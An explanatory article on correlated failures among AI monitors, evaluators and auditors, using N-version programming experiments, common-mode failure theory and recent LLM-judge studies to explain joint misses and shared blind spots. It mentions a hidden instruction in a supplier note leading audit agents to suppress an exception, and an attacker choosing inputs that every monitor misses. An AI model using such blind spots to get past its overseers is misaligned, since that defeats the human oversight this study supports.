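# Whether AI monitors, evaluators and auditors fail independently, and how removing shared trends changes the answer

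## What it means for overseers to fail independently

An overseer is any monitor, evaluator or auditor, human or AI, that checks what an AI system produces and does. People did nearly all of this checking while models were weak enough for a person to read and judge their output. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) write that as models become more capable, humans find it harder to evaluate and supervise them at scale, and that there is hope other language models can do part of both jobs.

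Developers usually have several overseers check the same system, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that the overseers make errors on different cases. Whether they fail independently is partly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what "independently" means, because two overseers can fail together very often without sharing any defect.

### Why developers stack overseers

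No known method of oversight catches everything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations acknowledge that this is true even of the method they favour, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They recommend investing in it alongside existing safety methods.

Safety engineers call the general strategy defence in depth. It combines several protections, each of which should be enough alone, so that the system stays safe even if some fail. In the "Swiss cheese" picture, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. According to the second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI developers are now adopting this strategy to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails.

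*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why combining safety techniques is attractive. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of one in a hundred. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten are individually much worse, but if their failures are independent and all ten must fail before harm occurs, the risk is one in ten billion. If the failures are instead perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail together, the risk is one in ten and the nine extra techniques do not reduce it. In practice, the risk lies somewhere between these two figures, depending on how correlated the failures are.

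### What monitors, evaluators and auditors do

A monitor watches an AI system's actions or outputs while the system is in use, and flags suspect ones. AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use AI models for this purpose, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one arrangement in which small detectors called activation classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word fragment) it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, available reasoning and whole sequence of activity for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and the like. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, the case goes to human teams, who should pause the activity unless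 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An evaluator grades outputs or tests a model. A familiar example is the LLM judge, a large language model that marks other models' answers. Goel and colleagues gave such judges free-text answers to 8,707 questions from a 14-subject benchmark. The judges had no answer key, so they had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was right.

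An auditor examines a system, its records or its developer's claims, either before release or after the fact. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company whose AI agent matches purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts and flags exceptions. The internal audit team uses a second agent to redo the matching from the logs and catch problems such as a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. Both agents run on the same model family, so a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that led the first agent to suppress an exception would tend to fool the second as well.

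### Misses, false alarms and joint misses

A miss is a real fault that an overseer fails to flag, and a false alarm is a flag on something harmless. A joint miss is a fault that every overseer in the set misses. If a developer acts whenever even one overseer raises a flag, only joint misses get through.

Correlation between overseers makes joint misses more common, but it also reduces the number of harmless cases they interrupt, because more of their false alarms fall on the same cases. If two overseers each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless cases, independently, together they will interrupt 9.75% of them. With correlated false alarms, that share is lower.

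Some stacks of overseers don't follow the any-flag rule. Panels of judges usually vote. In a chain like the one OpenAI describes, investigators presumably never see a fault that the first classifiers miss, and the later stages mainly weed out false alarms. The calculation of joint misses applies when each overseer looks at every case.

An overseer's miss rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a layer of 174 fixed pattern-matching rules and four LLM judges as gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. A gate could allow an action, block it, or refer it to a human. Of the actions that called for a block, one judge missed 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses.

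Designers usually justify stacks of this kind by multiplying miss rates. In Yang's data, counting referrals as catches, this works for one pair and fails for another. Of the 560 actions that called for a block, the rule layer missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the actual rate was 1.3%. Two judges from the same vendor missed 10.5% each, but they jointly missed 5.2% (29 actions), while independence predicts 1.1% (about six). The first result rests on only seven joint misses, and Yang claims to have detected no coupling between rules and judges, not to have established independence. The actions also came from written test collections, with no attacker adapting to the gates.

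### The joint miss probability for two overseers

Let pA and pB be the probabilities that overseers A and B miss a fault, and let ρ be their error correlation, here the correlation between their misses over the same faults. A value of 0 means that the misses coincide no more often than chance. From the definition of correlation it follows that

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the joint miss rate predicted under independence, and the second is the excess. When both overseers have the same miss rate p, the formula reduces to p² + ρ·p(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0, the overseers jointly miss 1% of faults. With ρ = 0.3, they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. With ρ = 1, they jointly miss 10%, the same as one overseer alone. The 5.2% for Yang's two judges corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43.

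A correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the joint misses in this example, and the multiplier grows as the overseers improve. If each overseer misses only 1% of faults, both would miss one fault in ten thousand if they failed independently, but about 31 in ten thousand with a correlation of 0.3.

How often two overseers agree is a poor guide to ρ. Two independent overseers that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of cases (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%) because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies predict.

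### The effective number of overseers

For larger sets, researchers often convert the correlation into a head count. The effective number of overseers is the number of fully independent overseers that would carry as much information as the actual, correlated set. For n overseers with equal miss rates and an average pairwise correlation ρ it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. The average of n independent yes-or-no errors has variance p(1 − p)/n, and correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance.

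As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that at ρ = 0.5, any number of auditors is equivalent to at most two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same effect for information sources in general and reported that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

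Measured panels of AI judges come close to such bounds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which gives 2.2 effective votes and a ceiling of 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36 and came to about 2.6 effective votes, less than half a vote more than the panel of nine.

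The effective number describes how noisy an average or a vote is, but not how often all n overseers miss the same fault, because that depends on more than pairwise correlation.

### One hundred faults

Suppose two overseers, A and B, check 100 faults, 50 of them easy and 50 hard. Each catches 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones. For any given fault, whether A catches it has no bearing on whether B does. The expected numbers are as follows.

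| Group | Faults | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40.5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 41 |

Overseers A and B each miss half of the 100 faults, so independence predicts 25 joint misses, but there are 41. The covariance of the misses is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, the variance of each overseer's misses is 0.25, and the raw correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Within each difficulty group, however, the correlation is zero, because A and B jointly miss 1% of the easy faults (10% × 10%) and 81% of the hard ones (90% × 90%), exactly as independence predicts.

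This can happen even if A and B share no code, training data or vendor. When A misses a fault, the chance that the fault is hard rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that B also misses it rises from 50% to 82%. Knight and Leveson found the same effect in software decades ago, when independently written programs failed together far more often than would be expected by chance.

The law of total covariance puts this in general form. The covariance of two quantities over a whole population equals the average of their covariances within groups, plus the covariance of the group averages. If A and B now stand for the two overseers' misses (1 for a miss, 0 for a catch) and Z for the group a fault belongs to, then

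cov(A, B) = E[cov(A, B | Z)] + cov(E[A | Z], E[B | Z])

where E stands for the average. In the example the first term is 0. For the second, both overseers' miss rates are 0.1 on the easy faults and 0.9 on the hard ones, each 0.4 away from the overall rate of 0.5, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The whole of the covariance comes from the second term.

The two terms can have very unequal effects. Suppose A and B also had a correlation of 0.3 within each group, perhaps because they descend from the same model. That would add 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 to the covariance and raise the joint misses from 41 to about 44. Removing all of the within-group correlation would then prevent fewer than three joint misses per hundred faults, while the difference in difficulty accounts for 16.

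### Two readings of the question

Failing independently can therefore mean two things. In the unconditional sense, two overseers fail independently if, across the whole mix of cases, their joint misses are as rare as the product of their miss rates. In the conditional sense, they fail independently if, among cases of equal difficulty, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. A and B are perfectly independent in the conditional sense but not in the unconditional one. Kohli uses both senses in a single paper, calculating the effective number of votes from the raw correlation and running a separate simulation that compares the judges' actual accuracy with the accuracy they would have if they were independent among items with the same correct label and a similar level of difficulty.

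A developer who wants to know how many faults will go undetected needs the unconditional answer, and a finding of conditional independence cannot replace it. If all 100 faults in the example were hard, even the raw correlation would be zero, because there would be only one group, but A and B would still both miss 81 of them.

The conditional answer matters more for diagnosis, since a correlation that remains among equally hard cases suggests that the overseers have something else in common. But a conditional correlation of zero does not show that every overseer would struggle with the same faults, because "hard" here means hard for overseers like A and B. An overseer C with the opposite strengths would catch 10% of the easy faults and 90% of the hard ones. C would miss 50 faults, just as B does, and its misses would also be independent of A's within each group, yet only 9 faults would get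 past both A and C.

The correlation between pairs of overseers also doesn't determine how many faults a larger group would miss. Ten overseers like A, deciding separately, would jointly miss about 17 of the 100 faults. Suppose instead that 39 faults lie in a blind spot where no overseer of this kind ever catches anything, and that each overseer misses 18% of the other 61. Each would still miss 50 faults, and any two would still jointly miss 41, with a correlation of 0.64, but ten would jointly miss 39. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly warn that a pairwise correlation puts an upper limit on the size of such a blind spot but doesn't reveal its actual size. In the blind-spot case, too, the correlation within groups is zero once the faults are sorted into those inside the blind spot and those outside it, so an analyst could describe the same pattern as shared difficulty or as a shared defect.

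Detrending amounts to choosing between the two readings. A shared trend is a movement common to all the overseers' errors as case difficulty, time or model capability changes. Detrending removes such a trend from the data before a correlation is computed, and the correlation that remains is called the residual correlation. In the example, an analyst who subtracts each group's average miss rate from the overseers' errors gets a residual correlation of 0, and one who leaves the averages in gets a correlation of 0.64. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Similarly, if every monitor in a set improves over a year, their misses will cluster in the early months and correlate over the whole year, even if they are unrelated within any single month. A residual correlation therefore means little unless the reader knows which trend the analyst removed and how. Yang's estimates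 of the share of the judges' excess joint failure that comes from difficulty range from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which other overseers supplied the measure of difficulty and whether a referral to a human counted as a miss.

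## Common-mode failure in redundant engineered systems

Engineers fit aircraft with several flight computers and reactors with more than one shutdown system so that a single failure does no harm. Common-mode failure, in which a shared cause makes several redundant parts fail at once, defeats this protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

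Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs, whereas identical pumps wear out at different times. In the late 1970s Chen and Avizienis therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and a vote among their outputs decides the result. This is the closest engineering precedent for a panel of AI overseers. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson set out to test.

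### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The programmers were 27 students in graduate and senior classes, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks them against 15 geometrical conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to address ambiguities found in an earlier experiment.

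Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The cases differed for each program because a common set might have filtered out the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th, heavily tested "gold" program. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's.

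The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some overlap would occur even with independent failures, so Knight and Leveson calculated how much to expect. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, and the versions fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

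P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all versions, of P₀·pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). What remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more fail. Over n inputs the number of such coincidences, K, should then lie close to nP, and the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures the distance in standard deviations. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the figures, independence predicts about 127 coincidences. The observed 1,255 gave a z of 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

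Programs from the two universities failed on some of the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 as well. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in a million, so if the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision their programs used. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to a flaw in the specification.

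The published counts also show that a small error correlation can make a calculation based on independence badly wrong. If two versions with the average failure rate failed independently, they would both fail on about 0.5 inputs per million. The actual average over all 351 pairs was about 13 per million, 26 times as many, and an error correlation of only about 0.018 accounts for the difference. Majority voting still reduced failures 19-fold, from 702 inputs per million for a single version to about 37 averaged over all possible trios. With independent failures, the majority would have failed on about one input per million.

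### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, repeatedly objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the first report.

The critics' broadest complaint was that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming, which they described as a rigorous development process. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the method and the procedure the critics had used in their own earlier studies. They also disputed that the programs were poor. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in a study by Kelly, although Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly's test inputs may have been unusually hard.

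Joseph thought 200 acceptance cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs beforehand, and that the acceptance run was only meant to screen out unusable ones. More testing might not have changed the result. In a separate study of eight program versions, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures.

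Avizienis and Lyu pointed to the small scale of the problem, which had a six-page specification and took as few as 327 lines of code. They contrasted it with their own flight-control project at UCLA, which had a 64-page specification. The reply noted that both projects were tiny by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

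Avizienis and Lyu also reported that their project found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson considered this the wrong measure, because many coincident failures in their own data came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Testing independence requires comparing failures input by input, and Knight and Leveson could find no such comparison in the UCLA papers.

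Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. He did not count it as a system failure when most versions fail but give different wrong answers, because the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson responded that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That seems right for an interceptor, but Joseph's objection has more force for oversight, where a disagreement between overseers can send a case to a human reviewer.

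Every study in the dispute used students, so none could show how professionals would have done. However, one Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program's failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none. The strongest reply was a replication in which a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, with Kelly as a member, collected the same type of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

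The critics were still right that the size of the effect depends on the problem and the process. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) suggests that the launch interceptor problem may be something of a worst case, because its logic hides many errors. Suppose a program's output is true if any one of several conditions is true. An error in one condition then shows only when all the others are false. Suppose this happens on a share *s* of inputs, and two programs make underlying errors independently at rates *a* and *b*. Their visible failure rates are *sa* and *sb*, and their visible joint failure rate is *sab*. If visible failures were independent, the joint rate would be *s*²*ab*, so joint failures are 1/*s* times as common as independence predicts, however small *a* and *b* are. If *s* is 1%, they are a hundred times as common, even though the underlying errors are independent.

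Better development also helped. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control project with a stricter process, no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 versions, and an average trio was about 13 times as reliable as a single version. Estimates of the gain from using three versions differ for the 20 NASA programs. The failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of about 30, while Bishop cites an unbiased estimate of only four.

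### Why separate work does not give separate failures

A year before the 1986 paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs written by programmers who had no contact with each other could fail together. They consider all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification, and define θ(x) as the proportion whose versions would fail on input x. In the terms used for AI overseers, θ(x) is the item difficulty of x.

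Now draw one input at random, as it would arise in use, and two versions at random. On this particular input each version fails with probability θ(x), and because the draws are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the joint failure rate that independence predicts, and Var(θ) is the excess. A variance cannot be negative, so versions drawn from one population fail together, on average, at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for practically every input. Real problems have easy and hard parts, so in practice the versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

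In the running example, θ is 0.1 for the easy faults and 0.9 for the hard ones, so the two terms are 0.25 and 0.16. Their sum is 0.41, which matches the 41 joint misses. The formula is the law of total covariance with each input as its own group. In Knight and Leveson's data, the first term is about 0.5 per million and the second is about 12.5 per million.

"Difficulty" has a broad meaning in this model. A geometrical trap, an ambiguous sentence in the specification and an error in a popular textbook all raise θ(x) for the inputs they affect. In the model, joint failures follow from any such variation in θ(x), but an analyst cannot use the model to determine which of these causes was at work.

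It does show that the benefit of more versions depends on how the system combines them. Under majority voting, adding versions helps on inputs where θ is below one half and hurts where θ is above one half, because most versions are expected to fail on those inputs. A majority vote of three overseers like those in the example misses 2.8% of the easy faults and 97.2% of the hard ones. Overall, it misses half of all faults, the same as one overseer, and a larger panel does no better.

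If one flag is enough to catch a fault, k overseers jointly miss a share E[θᵏ] of faults. This share always falls as k grows, but more slowly than independence predicts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a chain of AI verifiers that must all accept an answer before a system returns it. In one calculation, half of the answers start out wrong, each verifier catches 70% of the wrong ones, and the error correlation between two verifiers is 0.3. After five checks, independence predicts that 0.24% of the surviving answers are wrong, while the correlated model gives 4.7%. After ten, the figures are 0.0006% and 1.8%. The predictions differ because the wrong answers that survive early checks are mostly ones that this kind of verifier tends to miss, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. These figures come from an assumed distribution of difficulty,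 not from measurements of real verifiers.

### Versions that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee draw every version from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. An input that trips up programmers using method A may be easy for those using method B. On input x, both versions fail with probability θA(x)·θB(x), and the average over inputs is

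P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the two average failure rates. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two versions can in principle do better than independence. Overseer C in the running example, whose strengths are the opposite of A's, has a covariance of −0.16 with A, which is why only nine faults get past both.

Mixing methods brings some benefit even when the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, θA·θB is never larger than the average of θA² and θB². A pair with one version from each method therefore fails jointly no more often than the average for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. The mixed pair may still fail more often than the better of those two pairs, so a developer with one strong and one weak kind of overseer can do worse by mixing them than by using two of the strong kind.

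Negative correlation occurs in real programs, though the best-documented case arose by accident. Bishop describes an experiment on nuclear protection software in which the researchers could switch individual faults on and off and measure how often any two coincided. Some pairs of faults coincided far more often than they would if they were independent, and others far less often. In the pairs with strong negative correlation, one program's fault could only turn an output into a 1 and the other's could only turn it into a 0, so at least one program was always right.

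Nobody planned the negative pairs in that experiment, and the differences that developers do plan can be superficial. Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little relation to how many faults versions shared. Littlewood and Miller's result requires that the methods make different inputs hard to handle correctly, and writing code that looks different doesn't guarantee this.

### The beta factor

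Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants seldom know how demands vary in difficulty. They usually summarise common-mode failure with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures whose causes affect all the redundant components at once. If a component fails at a rate λ, its independent failure rate is (1 − β)λ and its common-cause failure rate is βλ. A faulty valve spring would count towards the first rate, while a flood, or a technician who miscalibrates every sensor in the same way, would count towards the second.

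Common-cause failures are too rare at most plants to estimate β from local records, so assessors often score a checklist instead. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, awards points for features such as physical separation of the channels, different technologies, simple design, analysis of past failures, staff training and control of the environment. A higher score gives a lower β, within a range of about 0.5% to 10%. The score reflects engineering judgement rather than a measurement of the system.

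If a shutdown channel fails on one demand in 100 and β is 5%, the common-cause part of its failure probability is 0.0005 and the independent part is 0.0095. With two channels, either of which can shut the plant down, the failure probability is about 0.0005 + 0.0095² = 0.00059. A third channel lowers it to 0.000501, and a fourth to barely below that. Simply multiplying the channels' failure probabilities would give 0.0001 for two channels, 0.000001 for three and 0.00000001 for four. The third channel adds little and the fourth almost nothing, because almost all the remaining risk comes from events that disable every channel at once. Reducing β to 1% would help more, since two channels would then fail on about 0.0002 of demands, less than half the rate that any number of channels can reach with a β of 5%.

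This version of the model assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. Some other models, such as the binomial failure rate model, give each component some chance of surviving a shock that hits them all. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, fitted 31 failure models, including models with simultaneous failures, to the same beta factor for pairs of components. A value of β measured on pairs therefore doesn't determine how much a third or fourth component would add.

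### A floor under the joint miss rate

The same reasoning sets a limit for any group of overseers with a shared cause of failure. Let γ be the share of faults that all of them miss for that reason, such as a kind of attack absent from everything they learned from. Suppose each overseer misses the remaining faults independently with probability q. A fault gets past all k overseers either because it falls in the shared blind spot, with probability γ, or because it lies outside the blind spot and every overseer happens to miss it, with probability (1 − γ)qᵏ. The joint miss rate is therefore

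γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As k grows, qᵏ shrinks towards zero while γ stays constant. A single overseer misses γ + (1 − γ)q of faults, so the group's beta factor is γ divided by that sum. In the running example, which has a blind spot of 39 faults, γ = 0.39 and q = 0.18.

With a γ of 1%, overseers that each miss 10% of faults have a β of 10%, and they perform as follows.

| Overseers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with a 1% blind spot |
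|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

In Dung and Mai's example of ten independent techniques, a blind spot shared by all ten and covering one fault in 100 would raise the risk that all ten fail from one in ten billion to one in 100. The error correlation between any two techniques would be only about 0.09, so a low pairwise correlation is little evidence that the joint risk is low.

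Han derives the same floor for AI verifiers and expresses it in odds. However many verifiers accept an answer, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of at most 1/γ, which is 100 in the table. He adds that γ is hard to estimate because it depends on rare faults that almost always get through. An analyst with ten verdicts per fault can hardly distinguish a fault that the verifiers never catch from one they catch 5% of the time.

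Extra checks can make a system's answers less accurate when it returns only those that every verifier accepts. If nearly every correct answer has some chance of rejection, while a few wrong ones almost always pass, a long enough chain of verifiers will remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. Han shows that this can happen even when each verifier, on average, accepts correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones.

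### Why diversity still helps, and one case where multiplying is valid

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it somewhat unfair that many engineers took the experiments and the theory as a verdict against software diversity. Without independence, two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 cannot be assumed to fail together on only one in a million. The second channel can still improve reliability, as the 19-fold gain from voting in Knight and Leveson's own data shows. Knight and Leveson themselves wrote in 1986 that N-version programming might still work but would be less reliable than independence predicts. Littlewood and Rushby also point to Airbus flight-control systems, which use diverse software and had apparently suffered no critical failure in very extensive operation.

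Testing cannot establish how reliable a particular pair of channels is at the levels aviation demands. The accepted limit for critical aircraft systems is about one failure in a billion hours, and testers would have to run a system for more than 100,000 years to expect to see one. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that channels fail independently at these levels, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

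Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem for one special design, prompted by the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. The plant had two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults, and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might reasonably believe it contained no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

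Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning it has a design fault. The argument has three steps.

1. If A works, or if B is perfect, the system does not fail. It can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
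3. B's perfection is a fixed property of its design, not something that changes from one demand to the next. Once pA and pB are known, A's failure on a given demand says nothing about whether B is perfect. The probability in step 2 is therefore pA × pB.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and an assessor puts the chance of a fault in B at one in 100, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The two numbers can be multiplied because pB is the chance that B's design contains a fault, which doesn't change from one demand to the next. If one in 100 were instead B's failure rate, multiplying would be wrong, because B might fail on the same demands as A.

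Some dependence returns when the assessor is unsure of pA and pB, because evidence against one channel, such as a poor development team, may also count against the other. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, the assessor can still set a conservative limit from three estimates. The evidence for perfection would have to be strong: a formal specification that captures the real requirement, a proof that the design meets it, and no failures in testing.

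### What carries over to AI overseers

The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller concern yes-or-no failures on a common set of inputs, so they apply directly to overseers, with θ(x) as the probability that an overseer misses fault x. Physical redundancy is a less reliable guide. Eckhardt and Lee note that hardware designers assume components share no design faults and fail mainly because they degrade independently. That assumption is unsafe for programs and AI models, whose failures come mainly from design or training rather than wear. A plant checklist that gives points for physical separation is of little use for assessing two language models, since running them in different buildings does not change what either has learned.

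Copies of one model are the extreme case. If a model always gives the same verdict on the same input, a second copy adds nothing. If its verdicts vary randomly from run to run, repeated runs catch some faults that a single run misses. The joint miss rate over k runs is again E[θᵏ], where θ(x) is now the model's chance of missing x. Faults that the model misses every time still get through. Han proposes changing the model family, the evidence or the type of tool instead of adding runs. He cites a test of 14 open models in which, on average, 64.5% of a model's own errors survived its self-checks, even though it caught the same errors when they came from elsewhere.

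Different AI models can also fail in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case entry test. Of these programs, 27 never failed on a million inputs, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the failing programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle.

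Changing the tool reduced the overlap only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different tools. Shared training data is an obvious possible cause. Ron and colleagues list it, along with overlapping model lineages, as a possible confounder, but their design cannot isolate its effect. The students in the 1986 experiment also made the same geometrical mistakes as each other, so some of the overlap may occur because the problem itself leads programmers, human or AI, to the same errors.

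Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of roughly 18,600 failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. When two of the three programs had the common fault, the vote failed on up to 419 inputs, about as many as a typical faulty program on its own.

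Developers may also make their overseers less diverse while improving them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, co-written by Littlewood, studies this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but can leave the versions less diverse. Overseers that all learn from the same collection of known attacks would face a similar risk, since they would improve on the same cases and keep any weaknesses the collection doesn't expose.

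The largest difference is who chooses the inputs. Knight and Leveson drew theirs at random, and Eckhardt and Lee average θ over the inputs expected in normal use. A person or AI system trying to get harmful work past a set of monitors looks for inputs on which they all fail. The average then matters less than the worst case, the largest value of θA(x)·θB(x) that the attacker can find. In the running example, an attacker who submits only hard faults gets 81% of them past A and B, instead of 41%. Against A and C, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time with either kind of fault. Complementary overseers are therefore more useful under attack than their average joint miss rate suggests.

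A possibly perfect channel would help here too. If an attacker can always defeat the complex overseer, pA is 1 and Littlewood and Rushby's limit becomes pB, the chance that the simple channel has a flaw to exploit. Finding such a channel is difficult. Designers can specify and verify a rule that blocks all outgoing network connections, but it protects only against harms that need a connection. Nobody has a formal specification of harmful conduct in general, and the fixed rules that Yang tested were far from perfect.

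## How to measure error correlation in a set of overseers

Eckhardt and Lee's theory uses each overseer's chance of missing each fault to predict how often overseers will miss the same fault. Nobody knows those chances in advance, so developers have to estimate error correlation from tests. The test results go in a grid with a row for each case and a column for each overseer, and each cell records whether the overseer judged the case correctly.

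### Building the test

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect cases with a known truth, both faults and harmless cases. Yang used 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 called for a block and 379 were harmless. For one of the three collections they came from, an independent annotator relabelled 224 cases blind, and the collection leaves out the 31 on which the labels differed. This makes the truth more certain, but it may also remove ambiguous cases on which overseers tend to err together.
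2. Have every overseer judge every case, separately and from the same information. Yang hid the written descriptions of the actions from the judges, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of actions to block contained a word that gave the threat away. Testers should also log which model answers. In 50 of 112 batches, one judge's verdicts came from a different model version than Yang had requested. For human reviewers, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends recording a judgement before the reviewer sees the machine's.
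3. Count misses over the faults only, and false alarms over the harmless cases only.
4. Report the results separately for each type of fault.

Counting misses and false alarms together can make overseers' errors look correlated even when they miss faults independently. Suppose two overseers each miss half of all faults, independently of each other, and never raise a false alarm. In a test with equal numbers of faults and harmless cases, each overseer errs on 25% of cases. Both err on 12.5% of cases, twice the 6.25% expected if their errors were independent across the whole test. The pooled correlation is 0.33, although the correlation among the faults is zero.

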